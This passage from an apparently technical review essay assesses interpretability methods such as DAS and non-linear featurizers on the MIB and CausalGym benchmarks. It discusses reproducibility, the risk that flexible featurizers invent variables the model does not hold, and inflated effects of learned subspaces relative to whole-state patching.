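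Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS at the layer-17 site with 768 updates and 12,256 examples, the same numbers as for PSI. Over three seeds, DAS scored 91.7 percent. The version of PSI behind their main multiple-choice results scored 90.2 percent, and two variants scored 92.0 and 89.0 percent. The standard deviations were up to 1.4 points, so they conclude that the methods perform about equally well.

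The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The matched runs confirm a tie already present in the main results, where PSI scored 92 percent on this variable in Gemma-2 at its best layer and DAS scored 93. Extra training is a reasonable explanation for PSI's largest leads, which are on the carry in Gemma-2 and the ARC questions in Llama-3.1, but nobody has tested it by repeating the matched runs there.

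The data for DAS and PSI are also only partly matched. Muratore and Mathis describe them as matched in the main text because both methods had the same number of prompts to copy from. According to the appendix, however, DAS still trains on the 251 prepared pairs, while PSI draws on 383 prompts in random combinations. DAS therefore trains on fewer distinct examples, although both methods process the same total number.

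Another of their experiments shows that the variety of prompts can affect the score substantially. They trained PSI with a fixed number of updates and changed only where the counterfactual inputs came from. PSI scored 89.9 percent with the separate counterfactual prompts in MIB's training data, and 84.2 percent when the counterfactuals were drawn from the 108 prompts that already served as base inputs. This drop of 5.6 points is larger than any difference between PSI and DAS in the matched comparison. Shuffling the pairings of counterfactuals and base inputs lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point.

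The baselines could probably improve as well. Mueller and colleagues write that they did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any baseline method. A carefully tuned new method may therefore beat the published DAS score without being better than an equally well-tuned DAS.

### What to report with a score

Public data lets outsiders retrain a method with other seeds, add a control, change the scoring rule, or break a score down by type of counterfactual. This is how they found the conflict between the two versions of the MIB paper, the failed reproduction on the token signal, and the effect of the training budget, none of which a private score would have revealed. Private scoring protects better against tuning on the test examples. It also uses the same evaluator for every entry, so developers cannot benefit, deliberately or not, from their own version of the filter or the scoring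 rule. Ideally, a paper would give both a public and a private score for the same trained featurizer.

A reader can repeat a public score, or find out why a repeat came out differently, if the paper states:

- The test set behind every number, public or private. This includes baselines copied from other papers, which may come from a different set than the new results.
- The version of the evaluation code, the exact model checkpoint, and the rule for reading the model's answer. For copied baselines, the version of the paper matters too, as the two addition columns show.
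- The number of training runs with different seeds and the spread of their scores, for the baselines as well as the new method.
- The rule for selecting layers, token positions and training checkpoints, with the number of candidates and the data used to choose among them.
- The training budget, given as updates and as the number of different prompts, since the number of passes hides differences in the amount of data. The number of settings tried for each method belongs here as well.
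- The number of test pairs before and after filtering, for each type of counterfactual. In Gemma-2, Muratore and Mathis kept 122 of 150 multiple-choice pairs. A researcher who gets a different count with the same model and data knows that something in the setup differs before training a single featurizer.

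## Non-linear featurizers and whether the variable is in the model

A score can be high and repeatable even if the language model never represents the causal variable, because a flexible enough featurizer can compute the variable itself. This makes the results of the 2025 competition harder to interpret. Both methods in its causal-variable track came from Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, who added non-linear functions to DAS and beat it by up to 12 points.

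### The two competition methods

The non-linear method adds a small neural network at the point where DAS mixes the rotated coordinates of the base and counterfactual runs. Arad and colleagues give two equations for it:

h = GeLU(W_u x)

x̂ = tanh(W_d h)

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the added network. The matrix W_u turns it into a longer list. GeLU acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero. The matrix W_d shortens the list again, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Training adjusts both matrices.

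With GeLU, the network can compute functions that no rotation can. Let s be the sum of two ones digits. Then GeLU(10(s − 9)) − GeLU(10(s − 10)) is practically 0 if s is 9 or less, and 10 if s is 10 or more. So two entries of h are enough to compute the carry from two digits, if x also contains a constant.

The orthogonal method is a simpler variant. It omits both matrices and GeLU, and passes the features only through tanh.

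The table below shows all the published scores for the two methods next to those for DAS, with the mean over layers first and the best layer's score in parentheses.

| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
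| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | none |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | none | 95 (100) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | none | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
| Answer position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |

The gains on the city attributes are larger than they look because the floor is high. If the floor is 50 for the country variable, DAS covers 16 percent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, and the orthogonal method covers 40 percent.

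Arad and colleagues write that both methods achieve "significant gains over DAS across tasks and models". The new methods do have a higher mean than DAS in 11 of the 13 available comparisons, but the evidence is strong for only one task in one model. All six gains of more than four points are on cities in Llama-3.1. The other seven differences range from −1 to +4 points, and six of them come from the multiple-choice test, which has 50 questions. Neither method has a score for Gemma-2, ARC or indirect object identification, and Qwen-2.5 appears only on multiple choice.

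It is also unclear whether the added flexibility caused the gains. Both methods have scores for five combinations of variable and model. The orthogonal method leads by one point in two, the non-linear method leads by three points in one, and they tie in the other two. If featurizers scored higher because they could compute more, the non-linear method should have a clear lead. Arad and colleagues also describe the projections as "low-dimensional" in their abstract, so part of the gain may come from using fewer directions than the DAS baseline.

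The most useful missing result is the non-linear method's score on the carry. The added network could easily compute a carry from the digits, so a large lead over DAS on this variable would have been a warning sign that the network was computing the carry rather than finding it in the model. A city's continent is harder to compute because no simple rule derives it from the name. A featurizer would have to memorise each city's continent, although 100,000 training examples may be enough for that.

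### How a featurizer can create a variable

Arad and colleagues themselves warn that a non-linear featurizer might find features that are not in the model. They base this warning on a theorem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if a featurizer can be any invertible function, any algorithm matches any network perfectly under five premises. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, as interchange interventions do. The premises are:

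1. The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the prompt. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, when its weights are still random and its numbers have unlimited precision.
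3. For every possible answer, each layer has some hidden state that makes the later layers produce it. This can fail in theory when the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector, but in practice language models seem able to output all their words.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes the variables, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
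5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

MIB's filter makes the last premise true for the scored pairs, because it removes every input that the model answers incorrectly.

Suppose, for example, that a model has memorised the answers to all two-digit sums and never computes a carry. We can still build a featurizer that passes the test for the carry. Each sum has its own hidden vector, by the second premise, so we can define the featurizer's first coordinate as the carry of that sum and its other coordinates as a code that identifies the sum.

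We now copy the first coordinate from 30+47 into 17+25. The result combines a carry of 0 with the code for 17+25. No real prompt produces this combination, so the inverse function can map it to any unused hidden vector. By the third premise, some of these vectors make the model answer 32. We choose one, for example a vector very close to the one for 10+22, and do the same for every other sum. The IIA is then 100 percent even though the model has no carry, because the inverse function combines the carry with the digits.

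The full proof extends this construction layer by layer. At each layer, some coordinates hold the algorithm's variables and the rest preserve everything computed earlier. The inverse function then maps to hidden states that lead to the algorithm's answer. A linear featurizer cannot do this in general, because it applies the same rotation to all inputs and cannot map each combination separately.

The theorem applies less directly to MIB than to the networks it describes. MIB intervenes at one token position at a time, but Sutter and colleagues prove the second premise only for a layer's activity at all positions together. They conjecture that it also holds at a single position, such as the last token. In "Paris is on the continent of", the model computes the vector at "Paris" before it reads the rest of the prompt, so the vector is the same whichever question follows. An intervention there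 would therefore need a single vector that produces "Africa" for the continent, "France" for the country and "French" for the language. Under the third premise, a suitable vector exists for each answer separately, but a single vector for all three is not guaranteed. This makes a test at the city's token harder to pass with an invented variable than a test at the last token, where the hidden vector can differ between questions.

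### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable featurizer exists, but not that anyone could train one from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues call the constructed featurizer an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network and its hidden states. They therefore tested what can be learned in practice with ordinary neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and reversible residual networks (RevNets). Every layer of a RevNet has an exact inverse, so the network can serve as a non-linear featurizer.

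They started with a three-layer network that was more than 99 percent accurate on the four-object task from Geiger and colleagues. With linear featurizers, the IIA for the variables that record whether a pair matches dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally conclude that the variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With a ten-layer RevNet as the featurizer, however, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

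They then ran the same test on a network with random weights. This network had learned nothing about the task, so it had no matching variable to find, but the most complex RevNet still scored above 80 percent at the first layer. Guessing would score 50 percent. The RevNet's score is the best of five runs, so a typical run may have scored lower.

In the same experiment, all three kinds of featurizer stayed at around 50 percent for the hypothesis that the network simply copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their RevNet, because further tests suggested that the hidden states do contain the first object. A particular non-linear featurizer can therefore fail on an algorithm even when the theorem implies that some featurizer would fit it, which limits how much the theorem matters in practice.

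The second set of experiments used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The causal model has one internal variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order ("A and B … A gave to B") or the reverse order ("A and B … B gave to A"). Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task. With a RevNet as featurizer and an intervention at the middle layer, the IIA reached 100 percent in randomly initialised models of every size. In the two smallest models, the IIA was lower after training than before, possibly because their hidden vectors had become so similar that the RevNet could not easily distinguish them.

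The largest model also shows how the result depends on the featurizer's complexity. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. A four-layer RevNet partly followed this pattern but dipped noticeably at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. Linear featurizers came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

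This pattern favours linear featurizers, since their scores depended on whether the model could do the task. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy without intervention, which suggests that even a linear featurizer can learn some of the task itself. This would not show up in MIB, because MIB filters out the inputs the model gets wrong, so its accuracy on the rest is 100 percent and IIA cannot exceed it.

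### Why hidden test data does not settle the question

A private test set cannot distinguish a featurizer that finds the carry in the model from one that computes the carry itself. A featurizer that adds the ones digits and checks whether the sum is at least ten gives the right carry for unseen sums, so it would score high on both the public and private test sets.

The RevNets in untrained models already passed a test of this kind, since Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out examples. Their proof relies on overfitting, and they list as an open question why the learned featurizers generalised to unseen data. For MIB's addition task, even a lookup table might pass, because nearly all sums in the private set probably also occur in the training data.

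Testing on new vocabulary is stricter. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of names, IIA was low on the new names. Their RevNet had apparently learned something specific to the training names instead of a general rule about name order. MIB's private set for indirect object identification uses new names and objects, so it could expose the same failure, but no competition entry attempted that task. Passing this test would not prove that the variable is in the model, because a featurizer that had itself learned the general rule would also pass.

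### What the competition methods apply at test time

Arad and colleagues state that the non-linear method applies its added network only during training. If so, the featurizer the organisers scored was linear, and the theorem does not apply to it. The added layers would have influenced the rotation learned in training but could not have computed anything during the test.

The 12-point lead on the country variable would then mean that Llama-3.1 has a linear subspace for a city's country that works much better than the one in the published DAS baseline. The lead would come from the training procedure, and a better-tuned DAS might find the same subspace. This explanation is plausible but a little surprising, since training had fitted the rotation to work with layers that the test left out.

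The rest of the competition report fits this account only partly. After the statement, Arad and colleagues warn, citing Sutter and colleagues, that non-linear featurizers can locate almost any feature. In their conclusion, they attribute the gains to "nonlinear mediator types", where a mediator is the part of the model that an intervention changes. But a method that is linear at test time has a linear mediator. In the next sentences, they refer instead to better ways to train existing mediator types, which matches a training-only network.

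A paper by the team could resolve this. BlackboxNLP invited participants to write technical reports of up to four pages, and Arad and colleagues cite one by Hirlimann and colleagues on non-linear modules in DAS, but it is not in the workshop's proceedings (BlackboxNLP, 2025). The three papers by competition teams in the proceedings are all about circuits, so the proceedings describe the causal-variable methods only in the short passages by Arad and colleagues.

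The submission rules are indirect evidence for the training-only account. Each team had to upload an inverse for its featurizer, and the added network generally has no exact inverse, because GeLU can turn two different negative numbers into the same output. This is not proof, since MIB also accepts SAEs, whose inverses are only approximate.

Whether tanh remains in the featurizer after training may matter less for the orthogonal method. Arad and colleagues do not repeat the training-only statement for this method, but suppose tanh remained and acted on each rotated coordinate separately. The intervention would apply tanh to every coordinate, copy some of them from the counterfactual, undo tanh, and rotate back. Undoing tanh restores each copied number to its original value, so the result would be the same as with the rotation alone, apart from rounding errors. The same is true of any invertible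 function applied to each coordinate separately, so such a function could affect the score only through training, or if the method never undid it.

Anyone with the uploaded files could check directly whether each method's featurizer is linear. A linear featurizer F satisfies F(a + b) = F(a) + F(b) for any two hidden vectors a and b. Testing this equation on a few hundred random pairs would take seconds.

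### Limits and controls for flexible featurizers

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear featurizers, but a benchmark would then miss variables that a model represents in some other form. Sutter and colleagues cite several possible examples, including days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers that lie on a helix. DAS can still handle some of these shapes. A circle lies in a plane, for example, and DAS can copy the whole plane using a two-dimensional subspace. However, other work in their survey found recurrent networks that store sequences in ways no linear subspace captures. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and restricting the featurizer to linear functions when there is reason to believe that the features are linear.

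Researchers can also report how the score changes with the featurizer's complexity. In the largest Pythia model, RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training progressed. Reporting only the eight-layer result would have hidden this. It is hard to decide how many points of accuracy should justify an extra layer. The same dispute arose over probes. Researchers proposed plotting accuracy against complexity or measuring how compactly a probe describes the data, but Sutter and colleagues write that the dispute was never resolved.

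Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained a probe to predict the labels. A probe can do this only by memorising them, so if it scores well on the control task, its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that the model represents the variable. In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions and found that adjusting for the control task reduced the gap between DAS and the other methods.

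For MIB's city attributes, a control task could assign every city a continent at random. If Cairo were assigned Asia, copying the variable from Cairo into a prompt about Paris should produce "Asia". The competition methods beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on the real attributes. If they also beat it by as much on random ones, memorisation would be the likely explanation. The test prompts would have to use the same cities as the training prompts, because a featurizer that had memorised those cities could still only guess on new ones, and its low control score would wrongly suggest that it had not memorised them.

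Testing with arbitrary labels does not detect a featurizer that computes a general rule. For addition, one could instead test a variable that follows a rule but the model has no reason to represent. Let X be 1 if the ones digits add up to seven or more and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the true carry minus X. An algorithm that adds the tens digits, X and Y gets every sum right. For 14+24, X is 1 and Y is −1, which gives 38. Setting X to 0 changes the prediction to 28. A model that tracks only the ordinary carry has nothing corresponding to X, so a method that scores as well on X as on the carry is probably computing both itself.

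A more direct baseline is to train the same featurizer, with the same settings and data, on a copy of the language model with random weights. Sutter et al. note that earlier work by Geiger et al. and Arora et al. found above-chance scores in random networks even with linear methods. The comparison matters more for non-linear methods, which can score 100 percent on a random network.

To run this baseline on MIB, researchers would have to reuse the test pairs that passed MIB's filter for the trained model, because a random network answers almost no prompts correctly and the filter would leave almost no pairs. Suppose a method scored 70 percent for the country variable in Llama-3.1 and 50 percent on the same pairs in the random copy. The featurizer's flexibility alone would then be unlikely to explain the 20-point difference. If the method scored 70 percent in both, the variable might still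 be in Llama-3.1, but the score would no longer be evidence that it is.

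## When a learned subspace changes the output more than the whole state

Linear featurizers are much less flexible than non-linear ones, but they too can produce effects that the language model does not produce itself. On some benchmarks, replacing the hidden vector's component along a single direction chosen by DAS changes the model's answer more than copying the entire vector, which includes that component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigates whether this excess comes from the network or from training the direction.

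In many of MIB's tests, copying a learned subspace should work better than copying the whole state. When the variable is the carry, for example, copying the whole state may also transfer the digits. It is puzzling for a subspace to do better when the predicted answer is the one the model gives to the counterfactual prompt, as in CausalGym's tests, because copying the whole state should then be hard to beat.

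### How a part can exceed the whole

Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates and the model's output is their sum. The base prompt gives (0, 0) and the counterfactual prompt gives (1, 0), so only the first coordinate carries the variable. Copying either the whole counterfactual vector or just its first coordinate into the base run raises the output from 0 to 1.

Now suppose we copy the value along a direction tilted 22.5 degrees from the first axis towards the second:

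| What we copy | Change in the hidden vector | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The tilted direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The tilted direction has a larger effect than the whole vector because it also moves the second coordinate, which is 0 in both prompts. The perpendicular direction moves that coordinate back and lowers the output by 0.207. Although the tilted direction has the largest effect of the three, it describes the variable's location less accurately than the first coordinate does.

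In general, let Δ be the change in the hidden vector between the two prompts, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. Copying the value along a direction d of length 1 then changes the output by:

effect of d = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

If we add up these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole vector. The effect of one part therefore exceeds the effect of the whole exactly when the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

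Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this to first order, treating the output as a linear function of the change in the hidden vector. The approximation is good at the final hidden vector, which the model converts directly into its next word. In 13 of their 14 models, the effects of the parts typically summed to within 4 percent of the measured effect of the whole.

For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect of any one direction depends on the angle θ between Δ and w:

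largest effect / effect of the whole vector = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees, the angle in the example. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the final hidden vector on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of 3.3. Most of the change between two prompts is perpendicular to the direction that determines the answer, so a tilted direction can change the output much more than the whole state does.

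The rest of the vector might also hold a second variable that favours the original answer, in which case a method that left it out would deserve its higher score. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on CausalGym's tasks about singular and plural verbs, where the two sentences differ in the subject noun as well as its number. They built new pairs that differ only in number, and DAS still scored higher than replacing the whole vector in all 84 combinations of model and task. This rules out the change of noun as the cause, but not some other feature that changes together with number.

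### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about one version of this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a subspace intervention can create a variable instead of finding one. It does so by combining two directions:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it.
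- A dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value in both prompts.

Copying along either direction alone doesn't change the output, but copying along their sum does, because the difference in the disconnected direction also moves the activation along the dormant one.

Their toy network has three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, copying h₃ from the counterfactual run gives an output of 5. Copying the component along the sum of the first two directions also gives 5, even though it leaves h₃ unchanged. It changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

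Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to choose the other name. They trained one DAS direction for this signal in the residual stream and another in the layer 8 MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. The earlier work had also found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. It computes 3,072 hidden numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

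The table below shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the gap between the two names' logits. A reduction above 100 percent reverses the average preference. The last column shows how often the model switched to the other name.

| What they interchanged | Reduction in the gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
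| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but copying only one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Makelov and colleagues called this effect an illusion because most of it vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They find it implausible that the MLP instead holds the signal twice, in two subspaces that cancel each other out, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair. They consider the residual-stream direction genuine.

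In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". Geiger, who had introduced DAS, also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the paper they criticised.

They first object that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it can also reject good directions. They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network. Part of this direction is disconnected, since raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. After removing that part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the unit that carries the signal looks like an illusion.

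The figure of 1.8 arises because Wu and colleagues leave the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as an interchange along a direction requires, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes the test. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the connected part of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling. This supports their objection, although their own calculation doesn't establish it.

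Their second, more general objection is that the hidden vectors from real inputs vary in some directions that later components ignore, and a representation can include those directions and still be faithful. Wu and colleagues would therefore treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

They also doubt that the GPT-2 experiment found such a case. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of the task right, so they read the result as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the gap matters even if it rarely switches the answer alone.

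In the MLP, the whole activation produces none of the DAS direction's effect. In the residual stream, the whole activation produces most of the effect, but the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine still has a larger one (140.7 percent versus 123.6 percent). A direction can therefore help locate a variable and still have an inflated effect.

### CausalGym's ranking

CausalGym ranks seven methods and scores whole-state patching in the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each method's published score by the score for whole-state patching. For DAS, the median ratio over the 29 tasks was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other six methods did so in 112 of 1,740.

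Some of the other methods' scores were too low because of the swapped token positions in CausalGym's code. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the 19 affected tasks on the five smallest models with the positions corrected. The simplest method, which takes the average difference between the hidden vectors of two groups of sentences, then scored 96–98 percent as high as whole-state patching, up from 58–78 percent. Linear probes also came close to 100 percent. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching and ranked first on every task.

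The correction therefore leaves DAS in first place but changes how to interpret its lead. Probes and average differences have almost exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, which is as much as the model itself transfers at that location. DAS has a larger effect. The choice of where to intervene does not explain this gap, even though CausalGym picks each method's best part of the sentence at every layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found in six models that whole-state patching had about the same effect at the places where DAS did best as at its own best places.

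CausalGym's own control had already provided similar evidence. The control subtracts each method's score on arbitrary next words, and after this subtraction DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest models.

A second published example is weaker. In a 2024 paper on sentiment, Tigges and colleagues reported that one DAS direction in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8 percent when they patched it at every token position of a layer. Copying the whole layer scores 100 percent by definition. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7 percent, but with an interval of 85 to 137, so the excess over 100 percent could be due to chance.

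### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which reaches zero only when the target answer has a probability of 1. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 on the counterfactual prompt, a direction that raises it to 0.9 still gets a lower loss than one that matches the model's 0.6.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this causes the excess by training DAS from the same starting directions with different losses, on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They intervened on the final hidden vector, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. When they trained with cross-entropy, the learned subspace had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model. When they trained with a squared error that penalises any departure from the whole vector's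 effect, the median distance from that effect was 3 percent.

The second result doesn't show that the new direction is the right one, since the loss was designed to produce an effect of that size. But the method, data and starting directions were the same in both cases, so if changing the loss can multiply the effect by two or three, the size of the effect is a poor measure of how well a direction isolates a variable.

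In 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS, which uses the same interchange as DAS but trains it by distribution matching. Its loss penalises differences between the model's probabilities for every possible next word after the intervention and its probabilities on the counterfactual prompt. They argue that objectives which maximise the probability of one answer are prone to overfitting. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiment, the median effect of CDAS was 0.91 to 1.06 times that of the whole vector, depending on the model, but individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

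CDAS would need a different target for some of MIB's variables. When the carry is copied from 30+47 into 17+25, the model's probabilities on the counterfactual prompt favour 77, but the causal model predicts 32. Training towards those probabilities would produce a direction that copies the whole sum.

The excess persists on held-out prompts. On new RAVEL prompts, cross-entropy DAS changed the output more than the whole vector did in 223 of the 224 cases where some single direction could do so. A tilted direction can push the output too far on unseen prompts as well as familiar ones, so a private test set of similar prompts would not expose it. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, but mainly because no direction could exceed the whole vector there.

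### Locations where the whole vector has no effect

Most claims about causal variables concern earlier layers, where copying one hidden vector usually transfers only part of the difference between two prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching in six small models, at 18,221 of these earlier locations (each one part of a sentence at one layer) and at final hidden vectors. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the locations (90 percent).

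At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect. A stricter test also copied the vector together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, in case the two had an effect only in combination. Most of the DAS effects at these locations were small. The median was 4 percent of the effect of replacing the entire prompt, and nine in ten were below 43 percent.

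Much of the effect comes from changes in attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend more to the altered position, even where copying the whole vector would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention patterns at their base-run values, the summed effect of DAS at the 4,300 locations fell by 75 percent.

In Pythia-1b, whole-state patching confirmed the path that Arora and colleagues had traced for negation, from "that" to the main verb. But DAS still found a strong effect at the first word, "No", after the information had moved to later words. In layers 6 to 8, intervening there with DAS had 1.1 to 1.4 times the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching the whole vector had at most 0.06 times the effect. A researcher who relied on DAS alone could wrongly conclude that the model still used the negation at "No" in those layers.

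CDAS reduces this problem only slightly. Of the 4,630 locations where patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, cross-entropy DAS changed the output at 4,300 and CDAS at 3,720. CDAS trains towards the model's final output on the counterfactual prompt, and a single early location may contribute nothing to that output. Using a squared error to train towards the effect of patching the whole vector at the same location worked better and gave effects close to that target, but it requires running whole-state patching before training.

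### What accuracy can reveal

MIB scores most of its tasks by accuracy, which doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose the base prompt's answer leads the counterfactual's by 3 in log odds. If copying the whole vector moves the log odds by 5 and copying only a learned direction moves them by 12, both interventions change the answer and get the same score. If they move the log odds by 2 and 5 instead, only the learned direction changes the answer, so its larger effect shows up as higher accuracy.

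Accuracy can therefore show the excess when whole-state patching still makes errors, but not when both methods are perfect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found both cases. DAS had the larger effect at 16,489 locations, and at 8,800 of these it also had significantly higher accuracy, with a median of 33 percent against 16 percent for whole-state patching. At 322 locations, both methods got every pair right. Sutter and colleagues had seen a related sign of the problem when a linear featurizer's accuracy exceeded the model's own.

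Tanyel and Ayvaz did not rerun MIB, so nobody knows how much of DAS's lead on that benchmark is excess. Subtracting the score of whole-state patching would not measure the excess for the carry and the answer position, because a good featurizer should beat whole-state patching by leaving other information unchanged. The same applies to cities when the prompt is about a different attribute from the one under test.

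The answer letter is a better place to look. Its predicted answer is always the counterfactual prompt's own answer. In Gemma-2, accuracy can't show an excess at the best layer, where whole-state patching is already perfect, but DAS leads by 34 points on average over layers. There are two plausible reasons for this gap:

- In some layers, the vector may hold the answer position too. Copying the position makes the model choose one of the base prompt's letters, and DAS is right to leave it out.
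- DAS may have found directions that produce the new letter in layers where the model itself does not yet pass it on.

MIB's pairs that replace only the letters could help separate these explanations. The correct option has the same position in both prompts, so copying the position can't pull the answer away from the new letter. If whole-state patching failed on these pairs at some layer and DAS succeeded, the second explanation would be more likely. MIB's published tables average over all kinds of pairs, so they don't show whether this happens.

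The same question applies to new methods that beat DAS. The better entries in the 2025 competition may locate the model's representation of a city's country more precisely, or they may change the answer more than the model itself does, and higher accuracy alone doesn't show which.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, with an uncertainty interval. Try the location alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use whichever gives the larger effect.
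2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective's choice of direction, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. The table below shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B when it has to judge a film from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". An effect of 1 is as large as the effect of replacing the whole prompt with its negative or positive counterpart.

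| Location | DAS | Whole vector | Ratio | DAS, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| Final hidden vector | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Patching the subspace learned by DAS changes the output more at "cherished" in layer 10 than at "sweet" in layer 8. Patching the whole state reverses the order. Almost all of the excess of the subspace effect over the whole-state effect at "cherished" disappears when attention is fixed. Fixing attention changes nothing at the final hidden vector, because no attention follows it. The excess there comes from the tilt of the learned direction, as in the two-dimensional example.

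The check needs no training or gradients and takes at most five intervention runs per test pair. Choosing the second part of the sentence takes more computation. A sentence with six parts requires 11 interventions per training pair, although researchers who test many locations can reuse most of these runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz have released OwnEffect, a library that does the calculations.

A direction can be wrong even when its ratio is near 1. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden vector, so the check would not flag it. A ratio below 1 does not count against a method either, because the network may need two parts of the sentence to produce the full effect. The reference can also be too low, since it misses effects that require three or more parts or the earlier tokens of a phrase.

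The check also works for SAEs and non-linear featurizers because it only compares measured effects, but their parts need not add up to the whole. The evidence for linear methods is also limited. Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained only one direction at a time, while MIB's DAS baselines use at least 16. They tested only base models, whereas MIB's Llama-3.1 is instruction-tuned. At these inner locations, they tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three grammatical tasks.

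## What low scores show and how far rankings carry over

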